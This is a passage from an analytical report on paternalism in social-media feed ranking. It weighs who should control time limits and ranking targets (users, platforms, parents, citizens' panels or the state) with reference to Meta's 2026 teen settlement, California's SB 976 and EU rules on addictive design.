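Among participants who restricted others at all, the fifth who chose most patiently for themselves allowed about €1 less to be taken early than the least patient fifth did. If people were removing the options they have trouble resisting themselves, the least patient should have been the strictest. Ambuehl and colleagues call the pattern they found *ideals-projective paternalism*, meaning that people push others towards their own ideals. It also appeared in opinions about real policies, where lighter drinkers were more in favour of raising alcohol taxes in a place where they did not live.

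Participants also wrongly assumed that other people were like them. The least patient expected others to take about €1.30 more on the day than the most patient expected. But they responded to information about others, imposing much more patience on people who described themselves as impatient and unhappy about it than on people who were content to be impatient. That is a reason for a platform to ask users how they feel about their habits before trying to change them.

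Choosing payments is very different from ranking posts. The experiment also left out one good reason for removing an option, which is to spare people the effort of resisting temptation. The later participants ranked all three payments without knowing which were available, so a restriction could not help them in this way. A platform also has records of what its users do, so it would not have to guess as these participants did. But the records do not show which choices are mistakes, and a designer who has to decide that may well project their own ideals onto users.

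### Four replies, and how far they go

No ranking is neutral. Thaler and Sunstein argue that a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and that whatever is there will sell better. Similarly, a feed has to put something first, and even a newest-first feed favours the accounts that post most. Ranking by engagement is therefore also a decision by the company, and an executive who defends it as leaving things to users overlooks this.

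This reply defeats the demand that a platform have no influence, but it can't justify any particular influence. A cafeteria manager who has to put something at eye level could ask the customers what to put there, or let them rearrange the shelves, rather than choose according to a personal view of how customers should live.

Serving people's own aims is different from imposing aims on them. Thaler and Sunstein want to steer people only towards goals they already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related distinction between weak and strong paternalism. A weak paternalist would make people wear seat belts if they care more about safety than convenience, while a strong paternalist would also force a helmet on a motorcyclist who cares more about the wind in their hair. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) makes this defence of a recommender that corrects for temptation,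 arguing that it imposes no moral constraints beyond users' own preferences or desires.

The defence works well when the user has one aim and the feed gets in its way, as when a misleading thumbnail draws in someone who wants to fix a tap. It works less well when the user has competing aims, such as laughing and sleeping. A platform that calls sleep the aim and laughter the temptation has chosen between them itself, and critics of the "inner rational agent" would say the user may have no hidden ranking for it to discover. The Cologne experiment suggests that the platform would then use its own ranking.

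Most participants in the "Digital Addiction" experiment chose to limit their own use. This is a strong reason to offer everyone good tools for doing so, but a weaker reason to impose a restriction on people who haven't asked for it. Some participants hardly overused their apps, and restricting everyone would inconvenience people like them for very little benefit.

**Users can consent.** This is the strongest reply, because an act that someone has agreed to no longer meets the definition of paternalism. Philosophers sometimes defend seat-belt laws on the grounds that people would agree to them if they thought about their tendency to neglect the future. A government can't ask every driver before every journey, but a platform can ask every user on screen, so it has little excuse for relying on what people would have said.

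Users must actually consent, and a sentence in the terms of service that nobody reads is not enough. The platform also needs a rule for when someone agrees to a restriction and changes their mind later that day. It can let users choose in advance whether they can lift a restriction immediately, after ten minutes or only the next day.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that people often consent to a recommender changing what they like, so recommenders should learn users' preferences about their own preferences. Someone might, for example, want to learn to enjoy jazz. *Position* (2026), which favours optimising language models for people's wellbeing, answers the charge of paternalism with user choice, reversibility and transparency, but concedes that opting in does not remove all paternalism. On a feed, the designer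 would still decide which options to offer and how to describe them.

A company might object that telling people about a default would spoil its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study of end-of-life care by Loewenstein and colleagues in which defaults worked just as well when people knew about them. Choosing medical care is very different from scrolling, but a platform could easily run the same test.

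### Opportunity instead of preference

Much of this debate assumes that the goal is to give people what they would want if they reasoned well. The economist Robert Sugden, a critic of the inner rational agent, rejects that assumption. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues for giving people more opportunity to get whatever they may turn out to want. He imagines a responsible person who accepts all their choices, past and future, even when these conflict. On this view, a user who plans an early night and then scrolls until 1 a.m. has made two choices, and nobody else needs to decide which one reflects what the user really wants.

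Sugden's approach would count against ranking feeds by wellbeing when users have asked for something else. It would also count against much of what platforms do now, since a user whose only option is an engagement ranking has few opportunities, however often they click. A feed with several rankings, good search and the option of using another company's ranking would give users more opportunities.

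But the number of options people have doesn't determine what the default should be. When Meta let users hide like counts, hardly any turned the setting on themselves, but many more kept it when it was on from the start. Both groups had the same two options, so Meta had to choose the default on other grounds.

The collective trap is also a problem for this approach. Each student was free to leave TikTok, but none could choose a campus without it. And the participants who gave up money to keep their time limits apparently wanted fewer opportunities that evening. A defender of Sugden could answer that being able to buy a limit is itself an opportunity, which is a fair defence of limits that people choose but not of limits that a platform imposes.

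### When the user is a child

Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, explains that the word comes from the Latin for "father" and means treating someone as a parent treats a child. The complaint loses most of its force when the user is a child. Mill thought that anyone who wants to interfere with a competent adult must justify it, but that with a child, whoever objects to the interference must give reasons.

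Mill respects a person's own way of living on the assumption that they have had a chance to develop one. A nine-year-old is still forming the aims that a reflective ranking would try to serve, and the feed may influence which aims they form. Bosworth's grandfather could decide about bacon with a lifetime's experience of it, but a child has little experience of a feed's pleasures or their consequences, and can't give meaningful consent to a company's terms.

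Behaviour is also weaker evidence of what is good for a child. At the Los Angeles trial, the plaintiff's lawyer produced an internal Meta document from 2020 showing that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook. This might mean that they found Facebook especially useful, as Zuckerberg's basic assumption would suggest, or that they found it especially hard to stop using.

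This makes "paternalistic" an odd objection to banning beauty filters, at least for younger users. The experts were worried about teenage girls, and the plaintiff had opened her Instagram account at nine. Zuckerberg testified that there was too little evidence of harm and that he sets a "high bar" for blocking tools that people use to express themselves. Mill might have agreed with him about adults, but under Mill's reasoning Meta would have to show why it should not step in for children. One employee, a mother of two, emailed Zuckerberg that she respected the decision but did not think it was the right one.

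Shifting the burden of proof does not show that a given restriction works, or that a company should be the one to impose it. A parent knows the child and usually wants what is best for them, while a platform has the child's viewing history and earns money from it. A 17-year-old has nearly the same claim as an adult to read about politics or religion without supervision, so protections that make sense at 13 should loosen as children get older. Turning on "take a break" by default is easy to defend for teenagers because it burdens them so little, but hiding whole subjects from them would need much better evidence.

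### Judging a particular design

Suppose a platform starts showing adults fewer arguments after 11 p.m. An engineer, auditor or regulator could ask four questions about it.

1. **Whose standard does it use?** The reviewer should look at cases where the ranking and the user's own answers disagree, and see which prevails. It also helps to imagine the same method promoting something the reviewer dislikes. Fox and Tannenbaum found in 2015 that people on the left approved of nudges illustrated with liberal policies and opposed them when the examples were conservative, while people on the right did the reverse.

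2. **Did the platform tell the user?** A notice could say, "We show fewer arguments late at night because many people tell us they regret watching them." If the company would be embarrassed to display its real reason, it probably shouldn't act on it.

3. **Is leaving easy?** The platform could ask a random group of users to switch the change off and count how many manage it within a minute. If most of them fail, the fact that few people have switched it off says nothing about whether they like it. The platform should also remember their choice the next night.

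4. **Could evidence show the designer wrong?** If the company assumes that people who switch the change off lack self-control and that everyone else agrees with it, no result could ever count against it. Before launch, it should name a result that would make it reverse the decision. For instance, it could give a random group of users a month on each feed, describe both plainly, and let them choose in the morning which to keep. If most choose the old feed, the company should bring it back. A company that ranks by engagement should have to answer the same question, by saying how much regret or harm it would need to see before it changed the ranking.

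## Deciding who has the final say

Suppose an adult sets a 30-minute daily limit on Instagram on Monday. On Tuesday evening the time runs out, and the user taps "ignore" on the notice that covers the screen. Experiments with time limits can show that the user wanted different things on the two days, but not which choice was the mistake. The app still has to respond to the tap, so whoever designed the button has already decided which choice it will follow.

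Deciding when a feed stops is a separate power from deciding how it ranks posts. A user who can decide when a feed stops may still have no say in whether it shows arguments or cooking lessons first. Most of the recent laws and court cases deal with when feeds stop, and few address the ranking target.

### Seven possible authorities

| Who decides | What they know | What they stand to gain | What can correct them |
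|---|---|---|---|
| The user now | Tonight's circumstances | Immediate enjoyment | Their own regret tomorrow |
| The user in advance | Their plans and past regrets | Evenings closer to the plan | A new setting, from the next day |
| The platform | Detailed records of behaviour and its own experiments | Advertising revenue from time spent | Lost users, lawsuits, bad press |
| A third-party ranking service | Whatever the user and the platform share with it | Fees, advertising or influence | Users switching to a rival |
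| Parents | The child | A rested child, and more oversight | The child's objections |
| A citizens' panel | Briefings and each other's experience | Very little | A second panel |
| The state | Evidence it can force companies to hand over | Public approval, and power over speech | Courts and elections |

Most built-in limits give the user the final say at the moment of tapping, so Instagram stays open. This suits someone whose sister has just posted photos of a new baby, but it makes the limit little more than a reminder.

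If Monday's decision is binding, the tap has no effect until Wednesday. This protects the plan, but a complete lock would also block a message from a friend in trouble, so a binding limit needs exceptions.

A delay may do better than either a lock or an immediate override. Suppose the user taps "ignore" on ten evenings in a month. On four of them, the user is glad the next morning to have stayed, and gains 3 units each time. On the other six, the user regrets it and loses 2 units each time. An immediate override yields 4 × 3 − 6 × 2 = 0, the same as a lock. If a ten-minute wait puts the user off on five of the six bad evenings and one of the four good ones, the total is 3 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 7. With other numbers, the lock or the immediate override would do better. A platform could estimate these numbers by varying the delay at random and asking people the next morning, although someone who prizes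 spontaneity might not accept their next-morning judgment as the standard.

The platform has the best records for such a study, but it also has the worst incentives. It could respond to the tap by ranking calmer posts after the thirtieth minute, or it could notice that this user ignores limits and stop suggesting them. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company makes no money from people who step away from its products (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

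A third-party ranking service is an outside company or group that orders the posts while the platform still hosts them. Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, and the browser extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reordered posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. Such a service could respond to the tap by showing only posts from close friends, but it couldn't close the app. To rank well, it would need access to posts that the user's friends had shared privately, and those friends have not agreed to that. A service funded by advertising would also have the platform's incentive to keep people scrolling.

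Parents have a say only if the user is a child. Under a settlement that Meta reached with American states in August 2026, a 15-year-old could ignore a 30-minute limit they had set themselves, but Meta would have to shut them out after two hours. Only a parent can lift the two-hour limit, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The parent knows whether the child has an exam tomorrow, but the teenager loses some privacy if the parent is to lift the limit. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) points out that the teenager must first link their account to the parent's, which lets the parent see the usernames of everyone the teenager exchanges messages with. A teenager with a hostile parent may prefer to keep the limit.

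A citizens' panel is a randomly chosen group that hears evidence and deliberates, as in a deliberative poll. It can't rule on an individual user's tap, but it could recommend a default wait for people who haven't chosen one. Meta has used deliberative polls, run with Stanford researchers, to ask people about bullying in virtual reality. Letting a panel set the weights in a value formula would give it much more power than that. A company that commissions a panel also picks the question and can ignore the answer.

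The state can't see the tap either, but it can make rules about the button, such as requiring a wait or forbidding the company to turn the limit off. It knows far less about any one person than a parent does, though it can compel a company to produce internal research, which no user or parent can do.

### Whom recent decisions put in charge

| Decision | Who gains authority | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|
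| Minnesota's 2024 act | The public, as a watchdog | None directly |
| EU rule on profiling | Users | Adds a feed not based on profiling |
| Los Angeles verdict, March 2026 | A jury, after the event | None directly |
| European Commission's preliminary finding on Meta, July 2026 | The regulator, if it confirms the finding | Would make ranking depend less on engagement |
| Ruling on California's SB 976, August 2026 | Parents | Lets the state require consent for minors' personalised feeds |
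| Meta's settlement with the states, August 2026 | Parents on time, teenagers on the type of feed | Adds a non-personalised feed for teenagers |

In March 2026, a jury found against Meta and YouTube in the Los Angeles case in which Zuckerberg had testified. Such a verdict makes a company pay for past conduct but lets it decide what to change. The company might rewrite the value formula, send fewer notifications, check ages more strictly or treat the damages as a cost of doing business. Another court order in 2026 reportedly required Meta to pay but not to change its feed. The platform keeps the final say in such cases, though it has more reason to fear another lawsuit.

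The states' case against Meta went further because it ended in rules. The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as plaintiffs. It lasted just over a week before Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion. The states will receive the money over ten years, an average of about $1.7 billion a year, or less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The court has since entered the judgment that puts the terms into force, according to PPC Land.

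Besides the two-hour limit, Meta must block teenagers from both apps between midnight and 6 a.m., except for messaging. It must also pause the app after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day. Videos at least 22 minutes long don't count towards the two-hour limit. The settlement also bars cosmetic-surgery filters for under-18s, a restriction Mark Zuckerberg once considered too paternalistic.

Meta must also offer teenagers a chronological feed of posts from friends and followed accounts, and let them turn off autoplay. EFF would like users of all ages to have these controls, but notes that a teenager who enrols in parental supervision transfers them to the parent. The parent needs the teenager's agreement to tighten the time limits but not to relax them. This is sensible because it gives older children some protection from an overbearing parent.

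These terms don't specify what Meta's personalised feed should aim at. A teenager who leaves it on could spend the full two hours on whatever the company predicts will keep them watching longest. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement also doesn't change infinite scroll. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law organisation objected that the settlement relies on parents to police their children instead of changing the default algorithms.

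Some terms depend on other companies. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent obligations, Meta's daily limit for teenagers falls to one hour and the night block expands to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Roughly $5 billion of the payment depends on the same condition. The clause fits the evidence that people who leave one feed often move to another, and it makes a student less likely to be the only one shut out while friends keep scrolling. But it also gives Meta's competitors a say in how long a child can use Instagram.

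An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are not otherwise binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents would then have authority over the limits without seeing the evidence on whether they work.

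### A mirror of users' interests

SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's verified consent. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these feeds as personalised streams built from past behaviour. The law also caps a minor's default feed at one hour a day. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to suspend the key provisions, arguing that curating a feed is speech protected by the First Amendment.

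On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused, because he thought the companies were unlikely to win. He wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". The Supreme Court treated content moderation as protected expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), and Davila accepted that a platform makes a value judgment when it bars posts about self-harm. But a platform that shows someone cat videos is only predicting that they will watch, not expressing an opinion.

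In this report's terms, Davila treated the feed as a readout of revealed preferences, which made it easier to regulate. Oddly, this reasoning would give a company a stronger free-speech claim if it demoted gossip because it considered gossip bad for people, which is a value judgment, than if it ranked purely by clicks. Ranking by predicted survey answers falls somewhere between the two. The model only predicts what users would say, but the company chose to ask whether a post was worth their time instead of whether they would come back for more.

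The mirror metaphor also describes ranking poorly. Users supply the behaviour, but employees choose which behaviour to predict and how much each kind counts. When X gave more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts, people's feeds changed even if their interests had not. A feed may also alter the interests it is supposed to reflect. Platforms could argue that setting these weights is an editorial choice. But a company that keeps whichever weights raise retention in a test may not be expressing a view about the posts, so a court could reject the metaphor and still reach Davila's result.

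The ruling is early, and the companies are still fighting it. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a second attempt to block the law in the same court also failed. In September, Google, Meta and TikTok urged the appeals court to step in, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). California responded in October, when the appeal was still undecided, that personalised feeds are habit-forming and harm children, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). Meta says the restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). That may be true, but one would also expect a change that large if the law did what its supporters want.

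The details of each company's ranking could matter on appeal. According to Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), the appeals court had required Meta to take part in any challenge to the law as it applies to Meta's feeds. A platform that gives real weight to its own view of quality may therefore have a better case than one that only predicts clicks.

EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation raised a different objection. They told the appeals court that the law violates young users' own First Amendment rights, because they need a parent's permission to see recommended posts. Mackey (2026) sets out this argument in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*. Davila's mirror doesn't resolve this objection, since a reader's right to receive other people's speech doesn't depend on whether the company arranging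 the posts has a message of its own. Teenagers can still follow accounts and search, but a gay 16-year-old in a small town may not know what to search for and may be especially reluctant to ask a parent for permission.

### Choices that few people make

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users control in a different way, by requiring the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their feed that isn't based on profiling (the automated use of personal data to predict what someone wants). Platforms don't have to make that version the default.

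The value of such a choice depends on how long it lasts. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court because Facebook and Instagram went back to the profiled feed when users reopened the app. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to preserve users' choice. If a setting expires overnight, users have to choose again just when they most want to start scrolling, and their preference at that moment overrides their earlier choice.

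Australia's proposed right to opt out of algorithms also relies on users to act, as does part of the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. That part would add an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The Act is not yet law, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, has taken a position (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026, *The Digital Fairness Act*). The Commission estimates that the measures could spare consumers €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of lost time. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users.

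Meta's own figures on hiding like counts support that criticism, since fewer than 1 per cent of users chose to turn the setting on. A regulator could instead require an active choice. New users would spend two weeks on each feed, in random order, and then pick one. The app would ask them again after six months. Because they would have used both feeds, their choice would be better evidence than a preference for a chronological feed they had never tried. Some people would find the questions a nuisance, and the companies would still design both feeds.

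A deeper limitation of these opt-outs is that they regulate the data a ranking uses but not its target. A feed ranked by predicted survey answers needs a record of the user's behaviour just as an engagement feed does, so someone who turns off profiling gives up both. The EU rule lets users who think the platform misjudges their preferences turn off profiling, but it doesn't entitle them to a feed that reflects those preferences more accurately. SB 976 would presumably also treat the two kinds of ranking alike, because both draw on past behaviour.

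Minnesota's 2024 act addresses the ranking target more directly by requiring platforms to disclose how they assess users' own views of the quality of what they see. The platform still decides how to rank, but if it collects users' opinions and then ignores them, outsiders can ask why. The most useful disclosure would be how often those opinions change which posts reach the top of the feed, since their weight in the ranking formula can mislead on its own.

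### When a government sets the target

Of the bodies whose decisions are in the table, the European Commission comes closest to telling a platform what to rank for. On 10 July 2026, it named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and Meta's highly personalised recommender systems in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It said Meta had not properly assessed the risks these pose to users' physical and mental wellbeing. The Commission had reached a similar preliminary finding about TikTok in February, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026).

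The finding applies to the ignored limit. Meta had pointed to its time-management tools and parental controls, but the Commission concluded that they did not deal with the risk effectively, the legal news service MLex (2026) reports. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) lists what the Commission wants instead: autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, real screen-time breaks, and a recommender system that is "less engagement-oriented". A break that the user can dismiss with one tap would probably not count as real. The Commission would therefore support the limit the user set on Monday, at least by making it harder to dismiss on Tuesday evening.

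The phrase "less engagement-oriented" specifies what Meta should reduce but not what should replace it. The company could give more weight to survey answers, rank for retention or show posts by date, and these would produce very different feeds. It could also add a model that is meant to predict survey answers but only reproduces its engagement predictions. The Commission could instead order a specific result, such as fewer posts at the top of the feed that users say were not worth their time. It would then have to choose a survey question, and so would itself be choosing part of the target.

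Verfassungsblog calls the legal basis contestable and the decision easier to understand as strategy and symbolism. The decision is also preliminary. Meta can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, and no penalty applies in the meantime, according to PPC Land (2026), which puts the possible fine at 6 per cent of turnover. That would be about $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue. On 30 November the Commission made separate commitments from Meta legally binding under the same law, but these concern reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. By early December, the Commission had not announced a final decision on addictive design.

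A government can require breaks and change defaults without judging which posts are good. Letting its officials enforce rules about content is more dangerous. Meta's settlement requires the company to keep limiting what teenagers see in categories such as nudity and restricted goods, and EFF warns that state attorneys general can now enforce those limits for ten years. Meta wrote the categories itself, but it has cited its rule on restricted goods to remove information about abortion medication, and has applied its nudity rule inconsistently to posts about breast self-examination. An attorney general who wanted less of this material could threaten to sue, and Meta would find it harder to rely on the First Amendment because it agreed to the terms.

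A law that told platforms to rank for wellbeing would carry the same risk on a larger scale. Current experiments can barely detect the effect of a whole ranking on wellbeing, so officials could largely decide for themselves which subjects were harmful. One government might pick celebrity gossip, and the next posts about religion or contraception.

Rules meant for children also affect adults, because a platform has to determine which users are children. Under the settlement, Meta must assess the age of every user in the states that signed. Within two years, its methods must misjudge no more than 10 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults. EFF notes that there is no equivalent limit on misjudging adults as minors, and that adults misjudged this way have only a right to appeal.

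### Dividing the decision

None of the seven authorities should have the final say over everything. For an adult's time limit, what the user decides in advance has the best claim, provided that they also choose how hard the limit is to override. For example, when a user sets a 30-minute limit on Monday, the app would ask whether tapping "ignore" should work immediately, after ten minutes or only the next day. If they choose ten minutes and tap "ignore" on Tuesday, the app would open after a ten-minute wait. The next morning it would ask whether they were glad they stayed, and after several such evenings it would offer to change the limit or the wait.

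Users can also make bad choices when they plan ahead, out of guilt or excessive ambition, so a strict setting should expire after a few weeks unless they renew it. They should preferably make that decision in the morning and not while the app is locked. This gives them a regular chance to correct the plan without letting them abandon it whenever they are tired in the evening.

Responsibility for the order of posts needs to be divided differently, because a user can choose between rankings but can't build or check one. The platform and outside services could each offer rankings and say plainly what each ranking is for. An auditor would check a feed that claims to show posts worth people's time against what people later say about it. The state would require the platform to remember the user's choice, give the auditor access and publish the results. None of this would require officials to say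 which posts are good. The auditor also needs to remain independent when it disagrees with the company, which is hard if the company must approve the appointment, as Meta must under the settlement.

Parents should have more authority when a child is young and less as the child grows up. A 13-year-old's parent might decide whether the feed is personalised, while a 17-year-old would make that choice and the parent could set only a late-night limit. Neither arrangement requires giving the parent a list of everyone the child talks to.

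Someone must still choose the default, which will govern most people because they never open the settings. The company has too much to gain from the choice to make it alone, and a government could use it to favour some content. A citizens' panel is better suited to this question than to any other in the dispute, because the default is a shared rule that rarely changes and can be chosen without knowing anything about a particular user. The panel would need to see the company's experiments, including those that reflect badly on it, and the company would need a duty to adopt the panel's choice or explain publicly why it had not.
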